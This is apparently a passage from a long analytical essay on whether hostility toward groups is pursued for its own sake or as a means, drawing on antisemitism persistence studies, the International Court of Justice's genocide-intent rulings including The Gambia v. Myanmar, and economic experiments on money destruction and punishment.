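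A rioter may be after loot, but someone who votes for an antisemitic party or writes to an antisemitic newspaper usually has less to gain personally. If the same towns stood out in all these respects, they probably had something in common besides an opportunity to steal.

The American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1937 that a motive can become independent of its original purpose, which he called functional autonomy. One of his examples was a man who goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. Hostility might develop in the same way. A man who owes money to a Jewish lender might denounce Jews hoping to escape the debt, come to hate them through years of denouncing them, and go on hating them after he has paid it off. Netanyahu thought something like this happened in the Inquisition.

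This process takes place within one person's life, but if hostility lasted from 1348 to 1928, parents, preachers and neighbours must have passed it on. A child who learned it from them might value the harm for its own sake without ever having used it for anything else. In that case, a means would have become an end for the town, although no individual had gone through the change that Allport described.

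But a child may inherit a belief rather than a wish to harm. People who grow up hearing that Jews poison wells may support an expulsion because they are afraid, and their hostility would then be instrumental even if the story had been useless to everyone for centuries. Voigtländer and Voth's evidence shows that hostile conduct persisted in the same places, but not whether people had inherited a fear or a wish to harm. They have also used German surveys from the 1990s and 2000s, which asked whether Jews were responsible for their own persecution and whether the respondent would mind a Jew marrying into the family. The answers are closer to what people think than their conduct is, but someone could object to a Jewish son-in-law without wishing him harm.

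The persistence may also have other causes. A town might have had weak authorities or few economic ties with Jews in both periods, which could have led to similar conduct even if no one passed on antisemitic attitudes. Medieval pogroms are an imperfect measure of antisemitism. If Jedwab and colleagues are right, whether a town attacked its Jews depended partly on how many people the plague had killed and how much the survivors needed credit, so some towns without a pogrom may have been just as hostile. This kind of error would usually make persistence look weaker than it was. Becker and Pascali found that the geography of antisemitism changed after the Reformation, which suggests that persistence was only partial.

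Much of this research is also open to the criticism that neighbouring towns resemble each other in many ways, so two hundred towns may provide much less independent evidence than two hundred unrelated cases would. The economist Morgan Kelly showed in 2019 that two sets of random numbers will often appear strongly related if each is generated so that nearby places have similar values. Studies of persistence therefore need to show that their results are stronger than this similarity between neighbours would produce by chance.

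Voigtländer and Voth found less persistence in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. The immigration finding supports the idea that families and neighbours passed hostility on, because newcomers would not have grown up with the town's stories. The trade finding has several possible explanations. Merchants who dealt with outsiders may have stopped believing the worst of them, or trade may have attracted immigrants. People in trading cities may also have been as hostile as anyone else but had more to lose by showing it.

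## How courts infer an intent to destroy

Unlike a historian, a court has to reach a verdict even when it is unclear which of two motives was at work. Genocide cases are especially hard because, as Green (2026) notes in *Genocide, in all the circumstances*, a government that intends to destroy a people is unlikely to say so. Judges usually have to infer the intention from what soldiers and officials did.

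The lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944. According to *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026), he meant it to cover the destruction of a group's culture and way of life as well as the killing of its members. The Genocide Convention of 1948 is narrower. It lists five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births, and forcibly transferring children to another group. Any of these is genocide if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". "As such" means that the target has to be the group itself, not just individuals who happen to belong to it.

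The destruction must also be physical or biological. Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (2026) reports that both sides in the most recent case accepted this. Edward I's expulsion of the Jews ended Jewish life in England for centuries, but an order to leave would not by itself count as genocide today, whatever his motive.

### Intent and motive

In law, a government's intent is what it is trying to do, and its motive is why. For example, a government might set out to kill a minority so that nobody is left to reclaim their land. It would intend to destroy the minority, but only as a means of keeping the land.

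| What the government wants | Does it intend to destroy the group? | Is its hostility terminal? |
|---|---|---|
| To kill the minority because it wants them to suffer | Yes | Yes |
| To kill the minority so that nobody can reclaim the land | Yes | No |
| To drive the minority out because it wants them to suffer in exile | No | Yes |
| To drive the minority out and take the land | No | No |

A court's verdict on genocide therefore doesn't show whether a government valued its victims' suffering for its own sake.

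In 2001, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that someone might commit genocide for money, political advantage or power, and that such a motive does not rule out an intent to destroy. It was reviewing the case of Goran Jelisić, a Bosnian Serb who murdered Muslim prisoners at a camp in Brčko and called himself the "Serb Adolf". The trial judges had acquitted him of genocide, partly because he seemed to pick his victims at random and let some prisoners go. The appeals judges thought a court could have convicted him on the evidence, but they did not order a new trial. Jelisić may well have enjoyed his victims' suffering, but that alone would not show that he was trying to destroy the Muslims of Brčko as a group.

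Lawyers also disagree about whether intent means purpose or knowledge. Suppose a government drives a minority into a desert to get their land, knowing that most of them will die there. The government intends to destroy them if knowledge is enough, but not if intent means purpose, because their deaths don't help it get the land. We could infer even less about motive from a verdict based on knowledge, since it would cover governments for which the deaths were only a side effect.

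### The only reasonable inference

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, held that judges need convincing proof of a general plan to destroy the group, or of particular circumstances that show the intent (paragraph 373). If they rely on a pattern of conduct, it must be one that could only point to such an intent. The Court clarified this test in *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), explaining that an intent to destroy must be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn" from the acts (paragraph 148). Another explanation that is conceivable but not reasonable therefore does not prevent judges from inferring the intent.

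Martin separates this rule of inference from the standard of proof, which is how sure the judges must be. The Court requires "fully conclusive" evidence. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic considers this practically the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt, a phrase the Court avoided because of its association with criminal trials. Judges might be certain that soldiers burned a village but still be unable to say what their commanders were trying to achieve.

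In the Bosnian case, the Court found genocide only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish the genocide, but not for committing it. In the Croatian case, it found no genocide. It accepted that Serb forces had killed many Croats, but thought the forces mainly wanted to drive Croats out of the areas Serbs claimed. Serb forces had often expelled or detained Croats whom they could have killed.

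How soldiers treat captives nearly distinguishes an intent to destroy a population from an intent to expel it. Killing captives serves the first aim, but soldiers who only want the population gone can let them leave. At Srebrenica, the Bosnian Serbs killed men and boys whom they had captured and could have expelled. This is good evidence of what the killers were trying to do, but it doesn't show whether they acted from hatred, revenge or a belief that the men would otherwise return to fight.

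### The Gambia v. Myanmar

In 2019, The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State. On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide (*The Gambia v. Myanmar*, 2026). According to Becker and Trapp's *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (2026), this was the first time the Court had held a state directly responsible for committing genocide.

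The case centred on what Myanmar called "clearance operations" in 2017. An armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), had attacked police and army posts, and Myanmar said its forces were fighting terrorism. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, at least 10,000 people died, more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh, and about 392 villages were wholly or partly destroyed. The judges examined events in three villages closely, then looked more briefly at several other places and at what the operations had in common.

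Much of the evidence came from two UN bodies, a fact-finding mission and an investigative mechanism. The Court considered the mission's methods rigorous but used its findings with some caution because the mission had applied a fairly low standard, "reasonable grounds to believe". The Court gave considerable weight to reports from the mechanism, which gathered evidence to the standard of a criminal trial.

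The Court first decided which of the acts listed in the Convention had taken place. According to *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026), the Court found that security forces had killed Rohingya on a large scale, caused serious bodily and mental harm, and imposed measures to prevent births. It did not find enough evidence that Myanmar's restrictions on basic goods and services amounted to conditions meant to destroy the group.

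The Gambia argued that the scale, nature and gravity of the attacks, and their focus on one group, left intent to destroy as the only reasonable inference. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* explains that The Gambia took these indicators from the Croatian case. The majority considered four kinds of evidence for intent.

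**Discrimination and earlier abuses.** Myanmar had passed discriminatory laws, driven Rohingya from their homes in earlier operations and spread hate speech that portrayed them as both subhuman and a violent threat. Calling people subhuman may express contempt, but calling them a threat gives a reason to harm them other than wanting them to suffer. The Court also ruled, by 14 votes to one, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. Speech can therefore be evidence of a state's intent without amounting to incitement.

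**Selective targeting.** Security forces attacked Rohingya villages and left non-Rohingya areas in the same places untouched. As with the Helmbrechts guards, this selectivity is strong evidence against indiscriminate brutality. But it doesn't show whether the aim was to destroy the Rohingya or expel them, because an army that wanted only to expel them would also have spared their neighbours. Myanmar's razing of villages and settling of other groups on the land are also consistent with either aim.

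Witnesses described soldiers taking infants from their mothers and throwing them into a river. The Court said it was hard to explain the targeting of children except by their membership of the group. This counters the claim that the victims were suspected fighters. It is weaker evidence against expulsion or collective punishment as the motive, since someone who wants to expel or punish a whole people also chooses victims because they belong to it.

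deHahn reports a finding that Myanmar's security forces killed 1.2 per cent of the Rohingya in the country. A low percentage does not rule out genocide, because the Genocide Convention covers an intent to destroy part of a group, and people often fail to do all that they intend. The Court said it was "fully convinced" that Myanmar meant to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya population.

### Rebels, expulsion and revenge

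The majority accepted that ARSA's attacks had happened, but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". The attacks might explain when the operations began, but they do not explain why soldiers killed infants, burned people in their houses and systematically shot at people who were running away. Milanovic points out that the vast majority of the victims were already in the military's power, so their deaths were not a by-product of combat.

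Six judges still dissented. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation. An army that wants a population gone may kill some people to make the rest flee, and burn their homes so that they have nothing to return to. Armies may also kill people who had no part in a rebel attack because they hold the whole community responsible for it.

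Green doesn't think expulsion explains the evidence, because if the army wanted the Rohingya to leave, it had little reason to shoot them as they fled. He also cites the replacement of their villages with other buildings, but this seems to fit expulsion at least as well as destruction, since a government that wants people to stay away has good reason to build on their land. The shootings are harder to explain as part of an expulsion, though the army might have meant to frighten people out of ever coming back, or the soldiers might have wanted revenge.

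The number of survivors gives the dissenters some support. More than 700,000 people reached Bangladesh, and an army determined to destroy them might have tried to close the border. This is weaker evidence if the army could not have stopped them or feared intervention from abroad. In the Croatian case, the Court compared how many people the Serb forces killed with how many they had the opportunity to kill. The same comparison in Myanmar would have to focus on people the soldiers surrounded or captured, since the survival of those who escaped early is weak evidence of what the army would have done to them.

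Myanmar denies genocide, and its leader, Min Aung Hlaing, has said his government will not comply with parts of the ruling, according to *Myanmar won't comply with 'inappropriate' parts of genocide ruling* (2026). His denial is weak evidence because he led the armed forces in 2017. The Court examined his statements when it considered hate speech.

### One inference, several intentions

A government can want both to expel a minority and to destroy it. It might kill a large part of the population so that the rest leave and cannot rebuild. Klamberg (2026) argues in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that an intent to destroy must be the only reasonable inference, but that the government may have had other intents as well. If the judges conclude that Myanmar wanted the land, they must still ask whether it intended to get the land by destroying the people who lived there.

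Klamberg reports that the judges agreed on this point but disagreed about what they could conclude from the evidence. An alternative explanation defeats a charge of genocide only if it accounts for the conduct without any intent to destroy. The defence that Myanmar wanted to expel the Rohingya is therefore incomplete, and the dissenters have to hold that Myanmar may have wanted only to expel or punish them.

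Before the judgment, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued that the level of certainty the Court requires and its only-reasonable-inference test were bound to make findings of genocide rare. A government with a plausible second reason for its conduct has a good chance of avoiding such a finding. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, instead warned the Court not to lower the threshold, because others could later use a weaker standard against the United States and its allies.

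Some lawyers think the Court has now done this. Cohen and Shany (2026) argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the Court's new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Coyne (2026) reports in *Two new articles on genocide* that the American judge Roy Altman has suggested the Court may have deliberately tried to change the definition so that Israel would be guilty in a later case. South Africa's case against Israel over Gaza is before the same court.

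The Court's wording gives Altman limited support. Milanovic finds that most of its discussion of the definition restates established positions, and that it kept the "fully conclusive" standard even though one of its judges had proposed a change. Cohen and Shany's objection is more serious, because judges can keep a test and apply it less strictly. We would expect ethnic cleansing to involve selective targeting, resettlement and mass flight. If the Court relied mainly on those findings, the line between ethnic cleansing and genocide has become less clear, but if it relied mainly on the killing of captives, infants and people in flight, the line is roughly where it was in the Srebrenica case.

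### Eliminating explanations or weighing them

Under the Court's test, judges list the reasonable explanations, discard those that the evidence contradicts, and find genocide if an intent to destroy is the only one left. Under Bayes' rule, they would instead keep every explanation and adjust its probability.

Suppose a judge considers three explanations for an army's conduct. The percentages below are invented, and the three middle columns show how likely each kind of conduct would be if the explanation were true.

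| Explanation | Before the evidence | Shooting people in flight | Killing infants | Resettling the land | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to destroy | 10% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 71% |
| Displacement only | 60% | 20% | 10% | 80% | 18% |
| Collective punishment only | 30% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

The judge first thought an intent to destroy was unlikely and now thinks it more likely than not. Under the Court's test she should still reject the charge, because the other explanations, with probabilities of 18 and 11 per cent, are surely reasonable. She could be just as cautious using Bayes' rule if she refused to find genocide unless its probability reached, say, 95 per cent.

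The two methods differ more when there are many alternatives. Suppose ten innocent explanations each have a 4 per cent probability. A judge who considers them one at a time may dismiss each as far-fetched and find genocide, even though there is a 40 per cent chance that one of them is true. Adding the probabilities prevents this mistake.

An army might also want both to displace a population and to punish it, without intending to destroy it. Punishment would account for the shootings, and displacement for the resettlement. Suppose the judge reassigns 20 of displacement's original 60 points to this combined explanation. She thinks that if it were true, the three kinds of conduct would have probabilities of 50, 20 and 80 per cent. The probability of an intent to destroy then falls from 71 to 57 per cent. A court that rejects displacement because it can't explain the shootings, and punishment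 because it can't explain the resettlement, has not yet ruled out that the army had both motives.

The result of Bayes' rule depends on the starting probability, and there is no agreed way to choose it. If the judge had started with a 1 per cent chance of an intent to destroy, and kept the other two explanations in the same proportion to each other, she would have ended at about 18 per cent instead of 71. The calculation also treats the three kinds of conduct as independent. If a single order to spread terror led soldiers both to shoot people in flight and to kill infants, counting these as two pieces of evidence exaggerates their weight. Elimination at least lets judges give reasons that the losing side can understand and dispute.

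Klamberg wants courts to adopt a method for testing whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent. Judges could do this without numbers, but they would have to say what the army would probably have done if it had wanted only to expel people, and then check whether it did something else.

Even a perfect method for inferring intent would not identify the motive. The 71 per cent in the example covers every reason an army might have for destroying a people, including hatred, fear and a desire for land, and the judge's verdict does not depend on how she divides it among them. To tell those motives apart, she would need evidence that a genocide court does not have to collect, such as whether the government would have stopped the killing if the Rohingya had offered to give up their land.

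## Experiments on why people harm rivals

Nobody can now find out whether Myanmar's generals would have stopped the killing in return for the Rohingya's land. In a laboratory, a researcher can let people get what they want without hurting anyone and count how many hurt someone anyway. The stakes are usually a few euros, but she controls what each person knows, gains and risks, so she can create cases, rare in history, that distinguish terminal from instrumental motives.

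### Helping one's own side without hurting the other

A soldier's fighting helps his own side and harms the enemy, so it doesn't show which of the two he wanted. The Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that the psychologist Gary Bornstein introduced in the 1990s, reproduces this ambiguity. Each player in two groups of three can keep some money or contribute it to a pool that pays everyone in the player's own group and takes the same amount from everyone in the other group. In 2008, Nir Halevy, Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv added a second pool, which helps the contributor's group without affecting the other.

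The table gives the payoffs that Weisel and Böhm (2015) used in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*. They also tried a pool that helps both groups.

| Choice | The player gets | Each of two teammates gets | Each of three rivals gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | €40 | €0 | €0 |
| Help own group and hurt rivals | €20 | €20 | −€20 |
| Help own group only | €20 | €20 | €0 |
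| Help both groups | €20 | €20 | €20 |

The original game offers only the first two choices. Contributing costs the player €20 and gives the two teammates a total of €40, so each group does best if all its members contribute. But if all six players contribute, the gains and losses cancel out and they end up with nothing. They would have had €40 each if they had kept their money, and €60 each if they had all used the harmless pool.

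In the 2008 experiment, players contributed at a rate of about 30 per cent when only the harmful pool was available. When they could also use the harmless pool, contributions to the harmful one fell to about 6 per cent, and total contributions rose. If most contributors had wanted to hurt their rivals, they would have kept using the harmful pool, which cost them no more. The rise in total contributions suggests that some players in the original game had kept their money because they didn't want to hurt the other group.

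Players strongly preferred the harmless pool, so most contributors seem to have had some objection to harming strangers. Players who did not care about their rivals would have had no reason to prefer either pool and might have used both about equally.

Even the remaining 6 per cent may not reflect malice. Using the harmful pool puts a player's group €40 per person ahead of its rivals instead of €20, so a player might use it just to win. A researcher could separate the two motives by adding an option that widened the lead by the same amount but did so by giving the player's own group extra money. Someone who wanted only to win would take the extra money, while a malicious enough player would turn it down to harm the rivals.

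Halevy, Ori Weisel and Bornstein reported a repeated version of the game in 2012. For a number of rounds, players could use only the harmful pool, so the groups built up a history of hurting each other. When the researchers then introduced the harmless pool, players again hardly used the harmful one. Harm that began as a means did not become an end in this experiment, but the players were strangers in groups with no past, and the process Allport described could take years.

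### Football fans and voters

Real rivals might behave differently, so Weisel and Böhm recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs, including the bitter rivals Borussia Dortmund and Schalke. They told each fan that the opposing group supported the fan's own club, an ordinary competitor or a traditional enemy. In the original game, 58 per cent of fans contributed, compared with 83 per cent when they had a choice of pools.

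When the choice was between hurting the other group and leaving it alone, 56 per cent of fans used the harmless pool and 23 per cent used the harmful one, which is much more harm than in the earlier experiments. But fans were no more likely to hurt supporters of the traditional enemy than supporters of their own club, so hatred of a rival club can't be the main reason 23 per cent used the harmful pool. Some fans may have wanted to win whoever the opponents were, and others may have misread the payoffs.

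Rivalry did matter when fans could show hostility by withholding help. Some fans had to choose between a pool that helped both groups and one that helped only their own, at the same cost to themselves. Overall, 35 per cent refused to help the other group, but 60 per cent refused when that group was a traditional enemy.

Weisel and Böhm found a similar pattern among 1,550 German students who supported mainstream political parties. The students were most hostile to supporters of the National Democratic Party, a far-right party whose values they considered immoral. About half of those who contributed against this group chose to hurt it when they could have left it alone. When contributors could help it at no extra cost, 85 per cent declined.

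People generally judge a harmful act more severely than a harmful omission, which may be why the fans and students were more willing to withhold help than to take money away. Refusing help is weaker evidence of a wish to harm than causing a loss, since someone may just dislike doing favours for an opponent. Still, the students could not have been indifferent to how the far-right supporters fared, because if they had been, about half of the students would have helped. They may have thought the supporters deserved nothing, or feared what the supporters would do with the money.

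The same preference for harming by omission would leave some harm out of the historical record. A count of pogroms, for example, leaves out neighbours who would never have joined a mob but refused to shelter its victims.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

In these games, a player could hurt the other group at no extra cost. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) tested whether people would give up money to make someone else poorer. Volunteers played in groups of four and earned money by betting. Two players in each group received more to bet with, and later an extra gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Each player could then anonymously destroy the others' money, at a price of 2 to 25 pence per pound destroyed.

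In the main sessions, 62.5 per cent of players paid to destroy other players' money, and the average player lost nearly half of what they had. Raising the price from 2 to 10 pence made no clear difference. But most players destroyed at least as much of the richest person's money as of anyone else's. Players who had not received gifts also considered whether the others deserved their money. These players seem to have wanted to correct an unfair distribution. If so, they would not have paid to destroy money if everyone had started out equal.

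Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, removed that motive. They paired 40 Dutch students, who earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements and had the same expected earnings. After each round, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's money without gaining or losing any money. Some students knew that their partner would find out. For others, a random process also destroyed some of the money, so the partner usually couldn't tell whether the student was responsible.

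Students destroyed their partner's money in 8.5 per cent of decisions when the partner would know they had done it, and in 39.4 per cent when the partner could mistake the loss for chance. Those who had earned little destroyed no more than the rest, which counts against envy as the motive. In both versions, destruction rose sharply in the last round, after which nobody could retaliate.

Because destruction was free, this experiment doesn't show that anyone would pay for it. Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, therefore charged for it and let people play only once. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of such experiments, reports that about 26 per cent of players gave up some money to destroy five times as much of their partner's when the loss could be blamed on chance, but only 10 per cent did so openly. The players were anonymous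 and would not meet again, so those who held back in the open version had no reason to fear retaliation. They may have held back because they would have been ashamed for a stranger to know, so open conduct can understate how many people want to do harm.

Not everyone who destroys another person's money in an experiment enjoys that person's loss. Jeon and Mago report an experiment by Müller and colleagues in which destruction fell significantly when players had something else to do, so boredom may explain part of it. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies, with 24,086 participants, of several kinds of game in which people could reduce others' earnings without making money themselves. On average, people did so at 29 per cent of opportunities. The rate was about 60 per cent in games of repeated theft and revenge, and 14 per cent in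 games that began with an opportunity to cooperate. Because the rate varies so much between games, no single figure can measure how malicious people are.

### Striking first out of fear

Someone who expects an attack may attack first. In Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, players could destroy their partner's money in a way that could pass for chance. Of those who did, 56 per cent expected their partner to do the same. Players who expected this resemble the frightened ruler, although destroying their partner's money didn't make their own any safer.

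In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo reduced the motive to retaliate by putting only one randomly chosen player's decision into effect. If a player's decision counted, nobody else's did, so that player had no harm to retaliate for. Almost half the players still paid to destroy money. Since the game again made some players richer than others, many of those who did may have been trying to reduce inequality.

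Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi that compared games in which both players could attack with games in which only one could. An attack also disarmed the opponent. About half the players attacked when their opponent could attack them, but only 4 per cent did when the opponent was harmless. If 4 per cent of players would have attacked in either case, fear accounts for more than nine in ten of the attacks on opponents who could attack. When the researchers let players buy a defence instead, most of those who had attacked did so.

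In a similar game by Abbink and de Haan, pairs of players built up earnings over several rounds, and either could pay to wipe out the other's earnings. The rate of destruction reached 78 per cent when both players had this power, but nobody used it when only one had it. Most attacks came in the first round, and pairs who got through it peacefully became less likely to attack later.

A frightened ruler should likewise stop harming his rivals if someone offered him an easier way to defend himself. But the researchers had told the players exactly what their opponents could do, while a ruler may believe in a conspiracy that doesn't exist.

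Fear doesn't explain all of the harm players do. Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5 per cent of players destroyed the money of a partner who could not harm them. Chowdhury and colleagues found a rate of about 11 per cent in a 2026 experiment with more than 400 Americans. Harm was free in that experiment, which may partly explain why it was more common than in the games where players had to pay to attack. The players had nothing to gain and no attack to fear, so these results are among the better evidence that a minority of people will harm a stranger for its own sake.

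### Rivals, crowds and hardship

Arbitrary groups don't seem to create much hostility. Simunovic and colleagues divided people into groups at random and found that they attacked outsiders no more often than members of their own group. Political and ethnic divisions have stronger effects. In the 2026 American experiment, players destroyed more when they learned the other person's party. Democrats responded strongly to party regardless of the other person's income, while Republicans responded only when they didn't know the income.

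Peers' conduct also affects whether people harm rivals. Bauer and colleagues studied adolescents in eastern Slovakia who could destroy the money of either a Roma or a member of their own ethnic group. The adolescents were more than twice as likely to copy destructive classmates or friends when the target was Roma. When their peers were peaceful, they hardly discriminated. An observer who saw only the peaceful groups would have missed the hostility towards Roma. A few enthusiasts may also have set the example in Battalion 101.

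In a later study with more than 10,000 participants, Bauer and colleagues found that the rate of destruction rose from about 4 to 13 per cent when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the harm to an individual. The rate fell again when group members had to discuss and justify their choices. Józefów is only a partial parallel. The policemen could see who was shooting, but each man could tell himself that the victims would die whatever he did.

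Hardship also makes people more destructive. Prediger and colleagues compared Namibian herders who had similar cultures but lived on land of different quality. Forty per cent of those in the poorer area paid to reduce a stranger's income, against 23 per cent in the richer one. Scarcity had therefore made the herders more hostile even where they gained nothing by it. Some of this was fear, but among herders who did not expect their partner to harm them, the rates were still 22 per cent in the poorer area and 7 per cent in the richer one. Jeon and Mago also report a 2025 study by Almås and colleagues in which extreme heat made people more destructive. If this is right, attacks may increase in bad years because people are under strain, as well as because they have more to gain or a better opportunity.

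### Punishment the offender never learns about

Punishing someone can deter future offences, so it doesn't show that the punisher wanted the offender to suffer. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) removed deterrence by keeping the punishment secret from the person punished.

Their game had three players. A punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a trustee, and the researchers multiplied the money by between 2 and 6. The trustee then chose to return none, a quarter or half of one player's share. Finally, the punisher could spend up to 5 more francs, and each franc spent took 2 away from the trustee. In open games, the trustee later received a letter about the punishment. In hidden games, he never found out, and he couldn't work it out from his payment because he didn't know how much he had originally received.

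The researchers had 111 men in Zurich play the punisher in 54 such games, each against different people. Even in hidden games, the men punished trustees more for returning nothing than for returning half. They did this for the bystander as well as for themselves, though they spent less when punishing for the bystander. When a computer had decided how much the trustee returned, the men punished less for the same outcome, so envy of the trustee's money can't explain all of the punishment.

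These men paid to hurt the trustee even though the punishment could not teach him anything. But they were more like the retributive ruler than the malicious one, because they cared whether the trustee was guilty. A malicious player would have had as much reason to hurt a generous trustee.

*Does suffering suffice?*, a 2020 paper on punishment, suggests that hidden punishment may be a habit. In ordinary life, people who punish wrongdoers gain a reputation for being trustworthy, and they may keep punishing when nobody can see it. If so, they are not aiming at the offender's suffering, or at anything else the punishment could achieve in the experiment. Researchers could test this by checking whether hidden punishment fades as players get used to secrecy.

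Players punished unfair trustees more when the trustees would learn of the punishment than when it was hidden from them. Crockett and colleagues attribute the difference to deterrence, but some of it may itself be retributive, since people who want revenge often want the offender to know why he is suffering.

After the games, the men rated their motives on a five-point scale. They gave deterrence an average of 3.1 and retribution only 1.8. Those who rated deterrence highly spent more on open than on hidden punishment. But the men's ratings of retribution did not correlate with how much they punished in secret. They may have been embarrassed to admit to retribution, or may not have noticed it in themselves. If people can't reliably report this motive minutes after acting on it, we should be cautious about what the Hamburg policemen said after twenty years, even when they had no reason to lie.

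### Are the categories worth keeping?

In 2001, Bushman and Craig Anderson argued that psychologists should stop dividing aggression into hostile and instrumental kinds. They thought the division confused an aggressor's goal with how much he had thought about the act, even though a man can plan his revenge for years and an experienced robber may hit people without thinking. They also objected that many acts have several motives. A boy who beats up a classmate may want to take his money, humiliate him and impress the other boys.

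These are good reasons not to sort every act into one of two categories. But they don't show that wanting someone's suffering is the same as wanting what it brings, and Anderson and Bushman still distinguished aggressors by their ultimate goals in their own 2002 review. The experiments can also allow for mixed motives, because researchers measure how much harm remains after they remove one of its benefits. If half the players attack a dangerous opponent and 4 per cent attack a harmless one, we can estimate how much fear contributed without assigning any player a single motive.

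The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai made a different objection in their 2014 book *Virtuous Violence*. They argued that people who commit violence usually feel that it is right, or even their duty, because it protects or repairs a relationship they value, and that most violence comes from neither sadism nor selfish calculation. For example, a father may beat a disobedient son to uphold his authority, or a family may kill a daughter to restore its honour.

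The claim that most violence is morally motivated helps explain why some people are violent even when it does them great harm, and why they may grieve for their victims. But moral motives can be terminal or instrumental. A father who hurts his son may think the boy deserves pain, or he may only want obedience and be glad to get it in a gentler way. The claim is also hard to test, because almost anyone can find a moral reason for his violence. As with the rulers who claimed to be saving souls, we would need to see whether people stop when the moral reason no longer applies.

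Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham tested one consequence of the theory in 2017. They predicted that regarding people as less than human makes it easier to hurt them only when the violence is instrumental, whereas many psychologists thought this was true of violence in general. Someone who robs a stranger may prefer not to think about the stranger's feelings, but someone who wants to punish a wrongdoer needs a victim who can feel pain and understand why he deserves it.

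Five studies tested whether people are more willing to harm those they dehumanize. In surveys, people were more likely to support sweatshop labour and drone strikes that killed civilians if they thought the victims had less capacity for thought and feeling. People who thought this about the targets were no more likely to support the death penalty or drone strikes that killed terrorists. In other studies, participants read about a stranger and said how willing they were to harm him. Dehumanizing descriptions made them more willing to harm him for money, but not more willing to harm him because he had behaved immorally.

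If this holds outside the laboratory, propaganda that compares a minority to animals should help people who want the minority's land more than people who want to punish its members. Accusing the minority of crimes would help those who want to punish more. Persecutors often use both kinds of propaganda, as in the hate speech against the Rohingya. But the participants only imagined hurting someone. Finding no effect on moral violence is also weaker evidence than finding one, because some people may already have been so willing to punish that a description could hardly make them more willing.

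### From small stakes to massacres

We can't use the share of players who harm someone to estimate how many people would join a massacre. Only six of the 395 football fans received the money they played for, so on average the €40 was worth about 60 cents. A player who pays 10 cents to destroy 50 cents of a stranger's money values the destruction at 10 cents or more, but his wish to do harm may be far too weak to make him kill anyone. And a fan who won't take €20 from a rival might behave very differently under orders, among armed comrades and after years of propaganda.

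The experiments are better evidence about what makes harm more or less likely. In 1997, Anderson and Bushman asked whether a laboratory study in which men who drink alcohol give their opponents stronger electric shocks tells us anything about men who beat their wives. They compared laboratory studies with research on real violence and found that provocation, alcohol and anonymity increased aggression in both. That is a reason to take seriously the effects of fear and of hiding in a group. But massacres also depend on governments, weapons and long campaigns of persuasion, which no experiment has reproduced.

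Students in laboratories do not seem unusually malicious. Karakostas and colleagues found that rates of destruction were about 15 percentage points higher in field experiments than in laboratory ones, after allowing for other differences between studies. They also found no sign that journals favour studies with more destruction. However, some participants in the field studies had lived through scarcity or war, so they differed from students in more than age and education.

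Chuah and colleagues came closer to the conditions of real persecution by studying Acehnese and Javanese people in Indonesia after the 1976–2005 civil war. Those who had experienced the conflict were more destructive in the game, especially towards the other ethnic group. They may have come to hate that group, or they may have learned to expect attacks from it. To tell which, researchers would have to repeat the game with partners who could not hurt the participants.

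## Experiments on how observers read motives

Historians, jurors and people who label data for computer programs have to work out a stranger's motive from what he did. Psychologists study these judgements by describing an act to volunteers, varying one detail and comparing the answers. The person described is usually fictional, so psychologists can't check whether an answer is right, but they can test whether irrelevant details change people's judgements and whether two groups explain the same act in incompatible ways.

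### What the rejected options offered

In 1965, the psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis described how an observer could infer a person's motive from a choice. The observer lists the consequences of the option the person chose and of the options he rejected, then crosses out those they share. Any consequence left for the chosen option could be his reason, and the fewer are left, the more confident she can be. She also learns more about him from a consequence that most people would dislike than from one that anybody would want.

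Suppose Edward I could have taken the Jews' houses and debts without expelling them. Then the property can't explain why he chose expulsion, which suggests that he wanted them gone. But Parliament also granted him a large tax that year. If the tax depended on the expulsion, he may have wanted only the money.

A reader of history will overestimate a ruler's terminal hostility if she overlooks a benefit like this or imagines a milder option that he didn't have. She will underestimate it if she assumes he hoped for a benefit that nobody expected at the time.

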